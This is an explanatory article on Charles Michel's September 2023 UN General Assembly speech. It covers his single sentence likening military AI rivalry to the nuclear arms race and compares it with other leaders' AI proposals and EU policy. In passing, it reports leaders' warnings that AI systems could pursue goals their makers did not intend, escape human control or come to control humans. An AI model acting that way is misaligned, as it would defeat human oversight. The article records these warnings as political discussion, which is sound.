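# Charles Michel's 2023 speech to the UN General Assembly and what it said about artificial intelligence

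## What did Charles Michel say about AI at the UN in September 2023?

Charles Michel, then President of the European Council, addressed the United Nations General Assembly on behalf of the European Union on 21 September 2023. Only one sentence of his speech was about artificial intelligence. It likened AI to the nuclear arms race of the last century and described it as a field of competition between states, above all in military affairs. The United Nations' official video of the speech, *European Union* (2023), lasts 21 minutes and 55 seconds. At Michel's average pace, the AI sentence took about 15 seconds.

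### The occasion and the speaker

Each September, leaders address the General Assembly in a series of speeches called the general debate. They set out their own priorities in turn, and no vote follows. The 2023 round ran from 19 to 26 September. Its theme, given in full in the French Embassy in Sri Lanka's *The 78th United Nations General Assembly* (2023), began with the words "Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity". Michel (2023) took the title of his prepared French text, *Rétablissons la confiance* ("let us restore trust"), from that theme. According to the Government of Monaco's *Monaco takes part in the 78th session of the ONU General Assembly* (2023), 153 heads of state and government attended. Joe Biden was the only leader present from the five permanent members of the Security Council, which hold a veto there.

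The EU is a permanent observer at the UN, not a member state. It has had that status since 1974, and its 27 members each have their own seat and vote, according to *EU calls for reform of the UN Charter*, the European Council's press release on Michel's speech. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, gave the European Council a full-time president. In May 2011, a General Assembly resolution let EU representatives speak in the general debate, though not vote. The president of the European Council has spoken there for the EU every year since.

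The president of the European Council has limited power. The Council, made up of the EU's heads of state or government, sets political direction but does not pass laws. Its president chairs the meetings without a vote and represents the EU abroad on foreign and security policy. The European Commission proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt or reject. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, was going through that process in September 2023. Michel could state a position for the EU or suggest a political idea of his own, but he could not commit the EU to a treaty on AI or promise the outcome of a law.

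He also spoke in line with the EU's aims for the UN year, which ministers had settled in July in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on EU priorities at the United Nations* (2023). The European Council press release gives the three overarching priorities as faster progress on the UN's development goals, stronger global governance, and global partnerships. AI was not one of them. *EU at UNGA 78*, a briefing from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also lists Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the EU's foreign policy chief on the programme in New York.

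AI was a prominent topic at the UN when Michel spoke. OpenAI had released ChatGPT ten months earlier, and the Security Council had held its first debate on AI in July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told that session he was "shocked and impressed" by generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* reports that delegates there called for an ethical and responsible governance framework. Two days before Michel spoke, Guterres opened the general debate by warning of a coming "Great Fracture" between powers. The UN's published text of his speech includes "diverging strategies on technology and artificial intelligence" among the signs of that fracture.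 Many leaders discussed AI in the days that followed, and an online compilation, *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, collects their speeches. Michel's mention of AI was therefore unremarkable, but he said notably little about it and treated it purely as a matter of rivalry between powers.

### One sentence in two versions

Michel's prepared French text differs in wording from the UN's official verbatim record of the meeting (A/78/PV.8). The English edition of the record prints translations of speeches given in other languages.

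| Prepared French text | Verbatim record, English edition |
|---|---|
| "Comme la course effrénée à l'arme nucléaire" | "A little like the frantic nuclear arms race" |
| "l'intelligence artificielle" | "generative artificial intelligence" |
| "surtout dans le domaine militaire" | "particularly in the military sphere" |
| "le terrain d'une compétition géopolitique" | "the arena for a new geopolitical competition" |

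The words "a little", "new" and "generative" appear in the record but not in the script. "A little" weakens the comparison, and "new" distinguishes the competition from older ones. "Generative" matters more because it narrows the subject from AI in general to one family of systems.

Michel probably said "generative" himself, since the word has no equivalent in his script and a translator would have had no reason to add it. Translation does explain some other differences between the English versions of the speech. For example, the script describes the UN system as "ankylosé", a medical word for a joint that has stiffened, which appears as "sclerotic" in English-language reports from that day and as "stuck in a rut" in the record.

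Other passages suggest that the record follows what Michel said at the podium. It includes a remark on slow progress towards gender equality that is not in the script. In the record, he also accuses Russia of using the Security Council to spread propaganda, disinformation "and, let it be said, lies", but the script doesn't include the phrase about lies. Arab News' *'Sclerotic' UN needs reform, Security Council system flawed* (2023), a press report based on the speech as given, quotes the same phrase. The record also lacks a line from the script that UN News (2023) quoted in *European Council President says it's time to put multilateralism back on solid ground*, in which Michel calls for a tripling of renewable energy targets. The record has only a general appeal for more countries to follow the EU's lead, so UN News probably worked in part from the written text.

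One account points the other way. Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats and tracks digital policy, summarised the AI passages of the whole debate in *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), and its line for the EU refers to AI without "generative". That line also omits the nuclear comparison, so the missing adjective is weak evidence. Michel most likely added the word as he spoke. The French edition of the meeting in the United Nations' *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2023), or the audio in the original language, could confirm this.

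The added word "generative" makes the sentence slightly odd. Most of what governments were then discussing as military AI, such as target recognition and autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action), does not depend on generating text or images. Michel may have had a specific military use of generative systems in mind, or he may just as easily have used the adjective because it was so common in 2023. Nothing else in the speech shows which, so it would be unwise to base an interpretation on that one word.

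### What the comparison asserts

The sentence about AI comes early in the speech, at the end of Michel's account of the world's problems. He opens with the mural in the Security Council chamber, in which a phoenix rises from a world in ashes, and then turns to climate, poverty and the war in Ukraine. He says the EU wants a multipolar world, with several centres of power that cooperate, and warns of a "bipolar confrontation" in which everyone has to take sides. The AI sentence comes immediately after this warning. Michel then quotes Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, as saying that the UN exists to save humanity from hell, not to bring it to heaven.

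The placement of the AI remark makes it look like an example of the two-bloc danger. The nuclear parallel supports this reading, since two powers dominated the Cold War arms race. But Michel does not make the link explicitly, and he names neither the United States nor China anywhere in the speech. A listener in 2023 would probably have thought of those two countries, but that is an inference from the order of the sentences and the politics of the time.

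Michel says explicitly that a geopolitical competition over AI is taking shape and that it is most marked in the military field. He compares it to the nuclear race, but the only clue to how the two are alike is the adjective "effrénée" (unbridled), so the likeness seems to lie in pace and lack of restraint. He does not claim that AI is as destructive as nuclear weapons.

The comparison also overlooks that governments built the nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies built the best-known generative AI systems of 2023. The sentence does not mention companies. If "generative" was Michel's own word, the omission is even greater, because companies were most visibly ahead of governments in that branch of AI.

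Michel also doesn't specify a remedy. He cites Hammarskjöld rather than the test bans, non-proliferation treaty and arsenal limits that the nuclear race eventually produced, any of which he could have used as a precedent for AI arms control. He may mean that a functioning UN is the answer to military competition over AI, as to other dangers, and the order of the passage allows this reading. But he mentions neither AI nor any other military technology when he sets out his plans for repairing the UN.

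Michel leaves out much of what worried other people about AI in 2023, including the possibility that humans might lose control of AI systems and the effect of AI on jobs. He mentions disinformation and human rights, but he ties disinformation to Russia's conduct in the Security Council and human rights to the principles of the UN Charter, rather than to AI. He does not name autonomous weapons, though they would fall within "the military sphere". He also does not mention the benefits of AI, although the debate's full theme included faster action on the development goals.

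The sentence on AI accounts for 23 of the about 2,430 words in the French script, just under one percent. In the English version it has 27 words, also about one percent. The word "intelligence" occurs once more, near the end, where Michel says he believes in "collective intelligence". He may have meant this to echo the sentence on AI, but he doesn't indicate that he did.

### The rest of the speech, and what others reported

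Michel spent most of the speech on subjects other than AI. He condemned Russia's war against Ukraine as a breach of the UN Charter and warned that existing climate plans would lead to 2.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century. He asked for poorer countries to get more money and a fairer say in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. He urged governments to finish a binding pandemic treaty by May 2024. The longest part was about the UN itself, and in it he proposed Charter amendments on the veto, Security Council seats and the role of regional organisations.

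The coverage focused on those parts of the speech. UN News led with the Charter, UN reform and the climate, and quoted Michel on a system "sclerotic and hobbled by hostile forces", but did not mention AI. *EU at the UN General Assembly* (2023), a summary from UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre in Brussels, covered the veto, Ukraine, climate, pandemics and finance, and did not mention AI either. The Turkish agency Anadolu's story, reprinted by AZERTAC as *European Council president says UN system 'sclerotic, hobbled'*, focused on the "sclerotic" UN and the veto. The EU's press release had Charter reform in its title.

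Arab News also reported the pandemic treaty and Michel's attack on the veto but left out AI. Its report contained two errors, which are a reason to treat same-day quotations with care. It described Michel as head of the European Commission, which was von der Leyen's post, and quoted him as saying "the planet is falling", when in the record the word is "boiling".

Diplo published two accounts, and only one mentions Michel's remark on AI. Diplo's *EU calls for UN Security Council reform*, which software generated from the recording of this one speech, covers UN reform, climate and finance but omits AI. The foundation's overview of the whole debate, which its experts edited, includes the remark as the EU's only entry among the AI highlights. The people compiling that overview were looking for AI. Reporters summarising the whole speech probably passed over the AI sentence because it contained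 no proposal and they could quote his attack on the Security Council instead. Lack of interest in AI is a weaker explanation, because when Michel said more about it at the Assembly a year later, UNRIC, the same UN information centre, quoted him on it in *"A Third World War is possible", says Charles Michel*.

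## Did he call for global AI rules or present the EU's approach as a model?

In his 2023 speech, Michel did not call for global AI rules or present the EU's approach to AI as a model. He asked for binding global rules on pandemics and held up European integration as an example to other regions, but he did not connect either idea to AI. In 2020 and 2021, however, he told technology companies that the EU's digital rules should influence the rest of the world, and in 2024 he told the General Assembly that AI needed to be managed globally.

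### The case for finding such a call in the speech

The best evidence that Michel called for global AI rules is his support for Our Common Agenda, the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report on reforming international cooperation. The report proposed a Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and suggested that the compact could promote regulation of AI in line with shared global values. It also listed autonomous weapons among the strategic risks that a new UN peace agenda should reduce.

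Michel's endorsement of Our Common Agenda is a very indirect way to call for AI rules. The report contains dozens of proposals, on subjects as varied as vaccination, taxation and the rights of future generations, and Michel did not single out the digital ones. He had also backed the Secretary-General's proposals a year earlier, in *Speech by President of the European Council Charles Michel* (Michel, 2022), which said the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future must be a "game changer" but never mentioned AI. If the endorsement amounted to a call for AI rules, the 2022 speech would contain one too.

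Two other remarks from 2023 are part of an argument about regional integration, though they can sound like references to EU regulation. Michel called regional organisations places where rules are made, and he said that the EU's example inspires others, meaning its example as a group of countries that chose to integrate. According to Agence Europe's *Charles Michel announces organisation of a summit between regional organisations and UN*, he described such organisations as a "new level of legitimacy" and a source of stability, and wanted them to have a larger role at the UN. He had made a similar point to the Assembly in 2021, when he said that integration projects in Latin America, Asia and Africa foster peace. The remark about rules could in principle cover the EU AI Act, but it would equally cover every other EU law, and Michel did not mention the Act.

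### What he asked for on pandemics and the UN Charter

The pandemic treaty shows how Michel spoke when he did want global rules. The European Council's *UN General Assembly, New York, 20-24 September 2021* (2021) records that he and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, had proposed an international treaty on pandemics. In 2022 he told the Assembly that governments must conclude the negotiations, and in 2023 he gave them until May 2024. The request had a named instrument, legal force, a negotiating forum and a deadline. (Governments missed the deadline and adopted an agreement in May 2025.)

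He gave none of these for AI. Negotiators were already working on the pandemic treaty, while the UN had no negotiations on an AI treaty for him to speed up. But the pandemic treaty had not existed as a project either until Michel and others began to promote it, so he knew how to launch an idea of this kind and did not try to do so for AI.

His most ambitious proposals concerned the UN Charter, and Agence Europe describes all three:

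- **The veto.** Michel said the current veto was open to abuse and left the Security Council "powerless". He wanted a mechanism that combined majority decisions with "moderate and flexible use of the veto".
- **Representation.** He pointed out that 60 countries had never sat on the Security Council and called an increase in its permanent members "inevitable".
- **Regional organisations.** He wanted the UN to give them a place in its work, which he thought would make the UN more legitimate and encourage the organisations to cooperate with each other.

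He also asked the other members of the Security Council to use a clause already in the Charter, under which a party to a dispute must abstain from voting on it. This was milder than his position in 2022, when he said a permanent member that starts an unprovoked war should automatically lose its place on the Council. The clause covers only decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, so it would not have stopped Russia from vetoing sanctions. The amendments were harder to achieve, because two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, must ratify any change to the Charter, so Russia could block any of them.

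Michel said less about AI than the EU's ministers had agreed, but he went further than they had on the Security Council veto. In its July 2023 priorities for the UN session, the Council of the European Union supported "comprehensive reform" of the Security Council and a stronger voice for underrepresented regions, especially Africa, but it backed only softer measures on the veto, including a French and Mexican initiative for restraint in cases of mass atrocities. Michel was therefore willing to go beyond the agreed EU line when a subject mattered to him.

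He also announced that he would soon arrange a summit of the EU, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the South-East Asian group ASEAN and the UN Secretary-General to discuss how they could strengthen the multilateral system together. Agence Europe does not mention AI as a topic. It is unclear whether the summit took place. UNRIC's report on Michel's UN address a year later does not mention it, and in that address he was still asking for regional organisations to have a consultative voice on the Security Council. This suggests that little had come of the plan by then, although a single news report is not conclusive.

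Michel did not argue that a larger role for regional organisations would give the EU more influence over any AI rules the UN later wrote, though it might have had that effect.

### What the EU wanted on AI that month

Michel could draw on an agreed EU position on AI. In the Council's July priorities, ministers called AI an area "of strategic importance" and wanted a "human-centric and pro-innovation approach" that would respect the rule of law, democratic government and people's rights. This passage appears in a paragraph on the Global Digital Compact, which they hoped would become a roadmap for shared global principles. They also supported a UN code of conduct on the integrity of information on digital platforms and an open, secure internet governed by many groups, not only governments.

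The ministers' text called for shared principles rather than a binding AI treaty, but this was still more than Michel offered in New York. It also placed AI under digital policy and human rights. Its separate passage on peace and security asked for stronger arms control and covered cyber risks and outer space, but didn't mention AI. Michel compared AI to the nuclear arms race and said nothing about digital policy, so his sentence did not summarize the ministers' text.

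AI was also not prominent in the EU's public messages before the session. EEAS's *Navigating Global Crisis for a more Equitable World* (2023), a web page that presented the EU's priorities two weeks before Michel spoke, has sections on the development goals, Ukraine, climate, infrastructure, humanitarian aid, health and multilateralism, but none on AI.

The EU's main project on AI was at home. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and JURIST's *EU dispatch* (2023) described it as on course to be the world's first comprehensive AI law. The proposal set different duties for different uses of AI:

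- It banned a few practices, such as social scoring of citizens by public authorities.
- It required risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit.
- It required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot.
- It left most other uses alone.

The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 and added duties for the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the final text in September and agreed on it that December.

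Michel may have left the EU's AI Act out of his sentence on AI because the law was unfinished and excluded military uses, the part of AI competition that worried him most. He could still have cited it elsewhere in the speech.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a global framework for AI in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, eight days before Michel spoke at the UN. Its three pillars were guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. Under governance, she suggested an international panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the UN's climate science panel. She called the AI Act "a blueprint for the whole world". Anyone who remembers a European president calling for global AI rules on the EU model that month is probably thinking of von der Leyen. Arab News also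 confused the two.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk uses, which would have applied from August 2026 under the original law.

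### Michel's own statements on AI, 2020 to 2024

Michel often spoke about digital policy before 2023, but he said much more about it to industry than to the UN. In *EU needs to be stronger not only for itself*, Michel (2020) told the General Assembly that the EU had an "ambitious digital agenda, in line with our fundamental values", and asked for fair taxation of digital business. He did not mention AI. He said that the EU's market was open "to those who respect its standards", and he raised the question of whether the EU sided with the United States or China, answering that it was "an autonomous force".

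He applied both ideas to technology a few days later, at a conference organised by the Financial Times and ETNO, the association of Europe's telecoms operators. In *The Digital in a fractious world*, Michel described an American model of "business above all" and an authoritarian Chinese model of state control, and said there was plenty of room between them for a "human-centred" one. He included AI in this model, arguing that "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI would give European companies a competitive advantage worldwide. He considered it unacceptable, for example, for insurers to apply AI to people's personal data to select clients and increase profits.

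Here Michel clearly presented the EU's approach as a model. He said that with its data protection law, the GDPR, the EU had wanted its standards to "set the tone worldwide", and that its regulatory power extended its influence beyond its borders. The EU would write rules for its own market, and foreign companies would have to follow them to sell there, so the method did not depend on the UN or a treaty. Michel also said that Europe had to be a leader in the technology itself to set global standards, a condition his UN speeches leave out. He therefore wanted to raise Europe's share of world chip production from 10 to 20 percent.

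He developed the argument at Masters of Digital, an event held by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. AENEAS's *Speech by President Charles Michel at “Masters of digital 2021”* (2021) dates the speech to 3 February 2021, about eleven weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In *Digital sovereignty is central to European strategic autonomy*, Michel (2021) praised the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread because global companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. His examples were the GDPR and two proposed laws on digital platforms and markets. He also said the EU's ambition was to "work with partners to deliver a rulebook for the digital economy". He hoped to begin with the United States, where a new administration had just taken office, but said the EU was ready to go ahead alone if necessary.

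The rulebook remark is the closest Michel came before 2023 to calling for international rules. It covered the whole digital economy, and the problems he discussed most were the abuse of personal data and the power of large platforms. He presented AI in the speech mainly as an industry that Europe should build according to its values. DIGITALEUROPE's *At Masters of Digital, President Michel outlined his vision* (2021) also reports that he stressed the need to work with private companies so that policy would meet future needs.

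He said little of this to the General Assembly. The European Council's summary of his September 2021 address covers climate, peace, strategic autonomy and pandemics, but not AI, although "shaping the global digital agenda" was among the EU's priorities for that session. In 2022 he spoke mainly about Ukraine, in a very different tone from the one he had used with industry. "It is not for us to give lectures," he said. "There is no master, no pupil." That attitude may partly explain why he didn't offer the UN's members EU law as a template in 2023.

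Michel had already described multilateral cooperation as "collective intelligence in action" in the 2022 text, with no reference to AI. This suggests that "collective intelligence" in the 2023 speech was a habitual phrase of his and not a play on artificial intelligence.

The G7 Information Centre lists Michel among the leaders at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. In their joint communiqué, excerpted by the Cabinet Office of Japan (2023), the leaders promised to advance discussions on "inclusive artificial intelligence (AI) governance" and on making different countries' approaches work together. Michel therefore shared in a commitment to international work on AI four months before he spoke in New York. But it was von der Leyen who spoke for the EU on the subject. In IEU Monitoring's *Quotes from President von der Leyen at the first session* (2023), she asks for guardrails and for AI systems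 that are "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin". A press statement from the EU–South Korea summit on 22 May, apparently Michel's, mentions the G7's discussion of supply chains (IEU Monitoring, 2023).

The Hiroshima summit also started a G7 process on AI, which by the end of October had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced systems. EEAS's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* says the Commission worked on both texts with its G7 partners. This work was under way when Michel spoke at the UN in September, but he did not cite it.

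Michel did not return to AI at his next major appearance either. In *Address of President Charles Michel at the Berlin Global Dialogue*, a week after his UN speech, he named reform of global finance as one of the main topics of the UN meetings. He called for "a new Bretton Woods moment", meaning a redesign of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. He described the digital transformation as a fundamental challenge and said that policymakers had to provide regulation and legal certainty, but he was concerned there with attracting investment.

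Michel did not ask the General Assembly for action on AI until 26 September 2024, in his last address to it as President of the European Council. In the passage that UNRIC quotes, he called data and AI "instruments of power", and even of economic and political domination, and said that they were now also "weapons of war". He said, "We need to manage this progress on a global scale," and expressed support for the Secretary-General's efforts to do so. The General Assembly's members had adopted the Global Digital Compact four days earlier, which gave him a UN agreement on AI to support.

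He raised the same military concern as in 2023, but this time he also mentioned economic power and proposed a remedy. "Manage" is vague and could mean anything from shared principles to a treaty. He did not say in that passage which AI uses governments should restrict, nor did he suggest that they copy the AI Act, which had been in force for eight weeks.

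## What did other leaders say about AI in the same debate?

Most leaders who spoke about AI at any length in the September 2023 general debate wanted governments to manage it together. Their proposals ranged from ethical principles to a new UN agency. A smaller group spoke, as Michel did, about AI and war. Most of them asked for a treaty, limits on weapons or talks at the UN, but Michel asked for none of these.

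### How many speakers raised AI

When Guterres opened the week on 19 September, he recalled that when he mentioned AI in his 2017 address to the Assembly, "only two other leaders uttered the term". He said AI was now "on everyone's lips" (United Nations, *General Assembly, Seventy-eighth session, 4th plenary meeting*, verbatim record, 2023).

That was an exaggeration, though interest had grown. Digital Watch (2023), a digital policy observatory that Diplo runs, counted 94 speakers on digital themes in 2023, up from 47 in 2017. The count covers every digital subject, including cybersecurity, disinformation and internet access, so it does not measure interest in AI. The count had already reached 92 by 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

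Digital Watch found that AI "featured prominently" in 39 speeches. It attributed 6,279 of the debate's 467,130 words to AI, which is 1.3 percent of the debate and a little over half of what speakers said on digital subjects. Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) reports that only a few countries, such as the Philippines and Rwanda, mentioned AI in the 2022 debate. About as many leaders talked about technology in 2022 as in 2023, but far more of them discussed AI in 2023.

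AI was still a secondary subject in the debate. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) describes a text analysis of speeches by 178 leaders and ministers, whose main shared concerns were climate, development and peace. Based on that total, about one speaker in five gave AI notable attention. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that few people were focusing on AI because the climate crisis was taking up "all of the oxygen".

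The count of 39 probably misses some speakers. Diplo called China "curiously silent" on digital issues, although Vice-President Han Zheng had talked about AI governance. Sri Lanka's president raised machine control of nuclear weapons without using the term AI, so a search for it would miss him. "Prominently" also overstates how much some speakers said about AI. Diplo's list of AI highlights draws on about 40 speakers, including Michel, who spent one sentence on AI, and Canada's ambassador, who named it in a list of things that worry Canadians.

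Leaders have talked about AI much more since then. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites a UN tally in which 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI in 2026, compared with five delegations in 2022. The UN tally probably uses a looser test than Digital Watch's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

### Proposals for governing AI

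Guterres announced that he would appoint a High-Level Advisory Body on AI within the month and that it would make recommendations by the end of the year. He also noted that some people wanted a new global body to supply governments with information and expertise on AI, and he named three possible models:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel;
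- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no power over governments.

These bodies do very different jobs, and Guterres did not choose between them. He said the UN was ready to host the discussions if its members wanted them.

Three other speakers backed a new body outright. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea supported an international organisation under the UN that would "discuss and set forth rules regarding digital ethics", according to Diplo, and planned a Global AI Forum to help create it. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, offered to host "the future international artificial intelligence agency", wording that implied governments had already agreed to create one, but he did not explain what it would do. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who handles the Holy See's foreign relations, wanted an organisation that would promote the exchange of scientific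 information on AI for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar task for nuclear technology under its statute.

Han, who spoke on the same day as Michel, wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for creating an AI governance framework, standards and norms, "with full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries". That condition would let each government keep its own system at home, so China could support a leading role for the UN and still accept only weak global rules. The forum also mattered to China because the G7, to which it does not belong, was then writing its own AI principles.

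The United Kingdom gave AI the most time. *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (Dowden, 2023) has roughly 1,600 words on it, more than four-fifths of the text. That would be about a quarter of all the words Digital Watch attributed to AI in the debate. Dowden focused on "frontier AI", the most capable models, and sorted its main risks into "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". This means people may use a system to do harm, it may cause an accident, or it may pursue goals its makers did not intend. He said many people think the creators of these systems can neither explain nor predict what the systems do.

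Dowden wanted governments to use the AI Safety Summit, which the UK would host that November, to reach a common understanding of the most serious risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and "losing control of the machines themselves". He also promoted the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team for testing advanced models, which he hoped would become permanent and work internationally. He rejected calls to halt development, saying he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". The speech was long at least partly because his government wanted to publicise the summit.

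Dowden also used a race image similar to Michel's, saying, "The starting gun has been fired on a globally competitive race." Unlike Michel, he included companies as well as countries in the race. But he said very little about military AI and mentioned defence only once, in a list of things that AI would change.

Other leaders asked mainly for rules and ethical standards. President Joe Biden said the United States was working to make AI technologies safe before their release to the public and promised to work with other countries, "including our competitors". American policy has since changed considerably. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

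Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was most worried about AI's effect on work. She argued that earlier machines had taken over physical tasks and freed people for intellectual ones, but that AI could replace the intellect as well, and "more and more people will no longer be necessary". She called for global governance mechanisms and for "algorethics", meaning ethics for algorithms, which Italy planned to put at the centre of its G7 presidency in 2024.

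President Nataša Pirc Musar of Slovenia wanted the Global Digital Compact to protect human rights at every stage of a technology's life. She also warned that governance should not impede research or economic development. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, said that a few hours earlier a mother had told the police that boys at her daughter's school had used AI to make and share pornographic images of the girl. He said all countries had an obligation to agree on an ethical framework.

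Some governments were more worried that a few countries or companies would keep AI's benefits to themselves. Indonesia's foreign minister, Retno Marsudi, said developing countries needed access to safe digital technology, including AI, to grow. Venezuela's foreign minister, Yvan Gil, wanted regulation to stop AI and other new tools from being concentrated "in the hands of a few".

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel and Prime Minister Robert Abela of Malta took opposite views of the danger. Netanyahu warned of AI-driven wars on an unimaginable scale and of an even greater threat, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". He urged the leading nations to act together, "however competitive" they were, but did not name a treaty, institution or forum. Much of his long passage about AI was on its possible benefits. Abela complained of "deluded media headlines about the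 machines taking over" and described six pilot projects in Malta, in areas from healthcare to traffic management. But he also called for global action to make AI "a global good", according to the United Nations summary of that day's speeches.

### AI, weapons and nuclear war

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the fullest account of how AI could make war more likely. He said AI-enabled weapons can be launched almost instantly, which leaves leaders less time to decide and may exclude humans from the decision. In a crisis, that time lets people check whether a warning is real. Balakrishnan recalled that the prospect of mutual destruction had restrained both sides in the Cold War, although there had been "several close shaves". He thought AI had increased the risk of escalation "exponentially". He gave no evidence for an increase that large, but the mechanism he described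 is plausible.

Michel compared competition over AI to the nuclear arms race, whereas Balakrishnan was concerned that AI would make nuclear weapons themselves more dangerous. His account of the danger suggests focusing on the time available for decisions and on human control. He asked for an inclusive dialogue at the UN about oversight of these systems and precautions against miscalculation. He also suggested that governments could learn from a UN working group on digital security, which Singapore chaired.

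President Ranil Wickremesinghe of Sri Lanka made a similar connection. In *Speech by H.E. Ranil Wickremesinghe, President of Sri Lanka* (2023), he said that nuclear conflict was again under open discussion, "potentially and apocalyptically triggered by autonomous control". He did not explain the phrase, which he used in a passage about record military spending of $2.24 trillion and the collapse of arms control agreements. He urged governments to restrain that spending. He also said that Sri Lanka had ratified the nuclear test ban treaty that year and joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons the day before.

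Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, recalled that a close call in the nuclear arms race in 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to build "conflict prevention infrastructure". She is quoted in *UNGA Disarmament Index 2023* (2023), a collection of quotations from the debate by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. She wanted governments to build such safeguards again, and was particularly concerned about the Indo-Pacific. She was discussing conflict between great powers and did not mention AI in this passage, but the same reasoning would have given Michel a remedy for the competition he described.

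Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal on military AI. Its foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, announced that Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico would present a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. He linked it to the Belén Communiqué, in which Latin American and Caribbean governments had called that February for a binding treaty on such weapons.

Several other speakers wanted legal limits:

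- **Antigua and Barbuda.** Prime Minister Gaston Browne feared that organised criminals would obtain autonomous weapons. As Reaching Critical Will quotes him, he asked the Assembly to imagine a drone with facial recognition that "scans, identifies, and eliminates its target". He supported Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.
- **The Holy See.** Gallagher wanted negotiations on a binding treaty and a moratorium on these weapons until governments had concluded one.
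- **New Zealand and the Philippines.** Both wanted international rules, and the Philippines planned to host a regional meeting on the subject in December.
- **Nepal.** Prime Minister Pushpa Kamal Dahal, who spoke on the same day as Michel, was concerned about AI's "dual use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. He called for multilateral regulation.

German Chancellor Olaf Scholz, who spoke two days before Michel, also wanted common rules. According to Diplo, he was referring specifically to generative AI as a weapon.

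A few leaders warned about AI and conflict without proposing a specific remedy. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine said that people could train AI to fight well before it learned to help humanity. Ralph Gonsalves, the prime minister of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, listed AI among the causes of insecurity and conflict and complained that the world was doing little about such threats. He had just warned that the war in Ukraine might open the gates to "a nuclear Armageddon", according to the United Nations' *A/78/PV.12* (2023), the record of the meeting. Nicaragua's foreign minister, Denis Moncada, said that technologies such as AI become weapons of mass destruction in malevolent hands.

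### How Michel's sentence compares

Michel was among the briefest speakers on AI, with 27 words on the subject in the English record. The 39 speeches in Digital Watch's count average about 160 words on AI, or about 120 without Dowden's. The representatives of Ethiopia, Somalia and Indonesia also gave AI about a sentence each.

Michel offered no remedy, though one would have taken only a sentence or two. Han supported a leading role for the UN in a sentence only a few words longer than Michel's. Sánchez offered a headquarters in one sentence, and Dahal argued for regulation in two. Michel could also have welcomed the advisory body that Guterres had announced two days earlier, as the leaders of Slovenia, South Korea and Monaco did before him.

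Like Michel, many speakers worried about military AI, but most discussed particular weapons or the loss of human control over the use of force. Michel was concerned with rivalry between states, which is harder to address with a rule about any one weapon.

Leaders of EU member states made the case for AI governance that Michel did not make. Sánchez said that Europe had a responsibility to ensure a "person-centered and rights-oriented" digital transformation and to lay the groundwork for regulating AI. Spain then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, so its officials were negotiating the AI Act on behalf of the member states, although Sánchez did not name the law in that passage. Bulgaria's president, Rumen Radev, advocated a human-centred and innovation-driven approach, much like the one EU ministers had agreed in July. Sweden's foreign minister, Tobias Billström,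 noted that his country and Rwanda were jointly leading the work on the Global Digital Compact. Scholz, Meloni, Pirc Musar, Sánchez and Radev had all spoken before Michel, but there is no evidence that he planned his speech around theirs.

These comparisons show what leaders chose to discuss more than what their governments were doing about AI. Japan had started the G7's work on AI, yet Diplo's list of AI highlights has only one remark from its prime minister, Kishida Fumio, about that process. The EU was close to adopting a comprehensive AI law. The UK was not preparing one, though its representative spent most of his speech on AI. Michel's brevity is therefore good evidence that he did not want to use this speech to promote AI rules, but it is not a reliable measure of how much the EU cared about them.

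## What became of the military AI competition he described?

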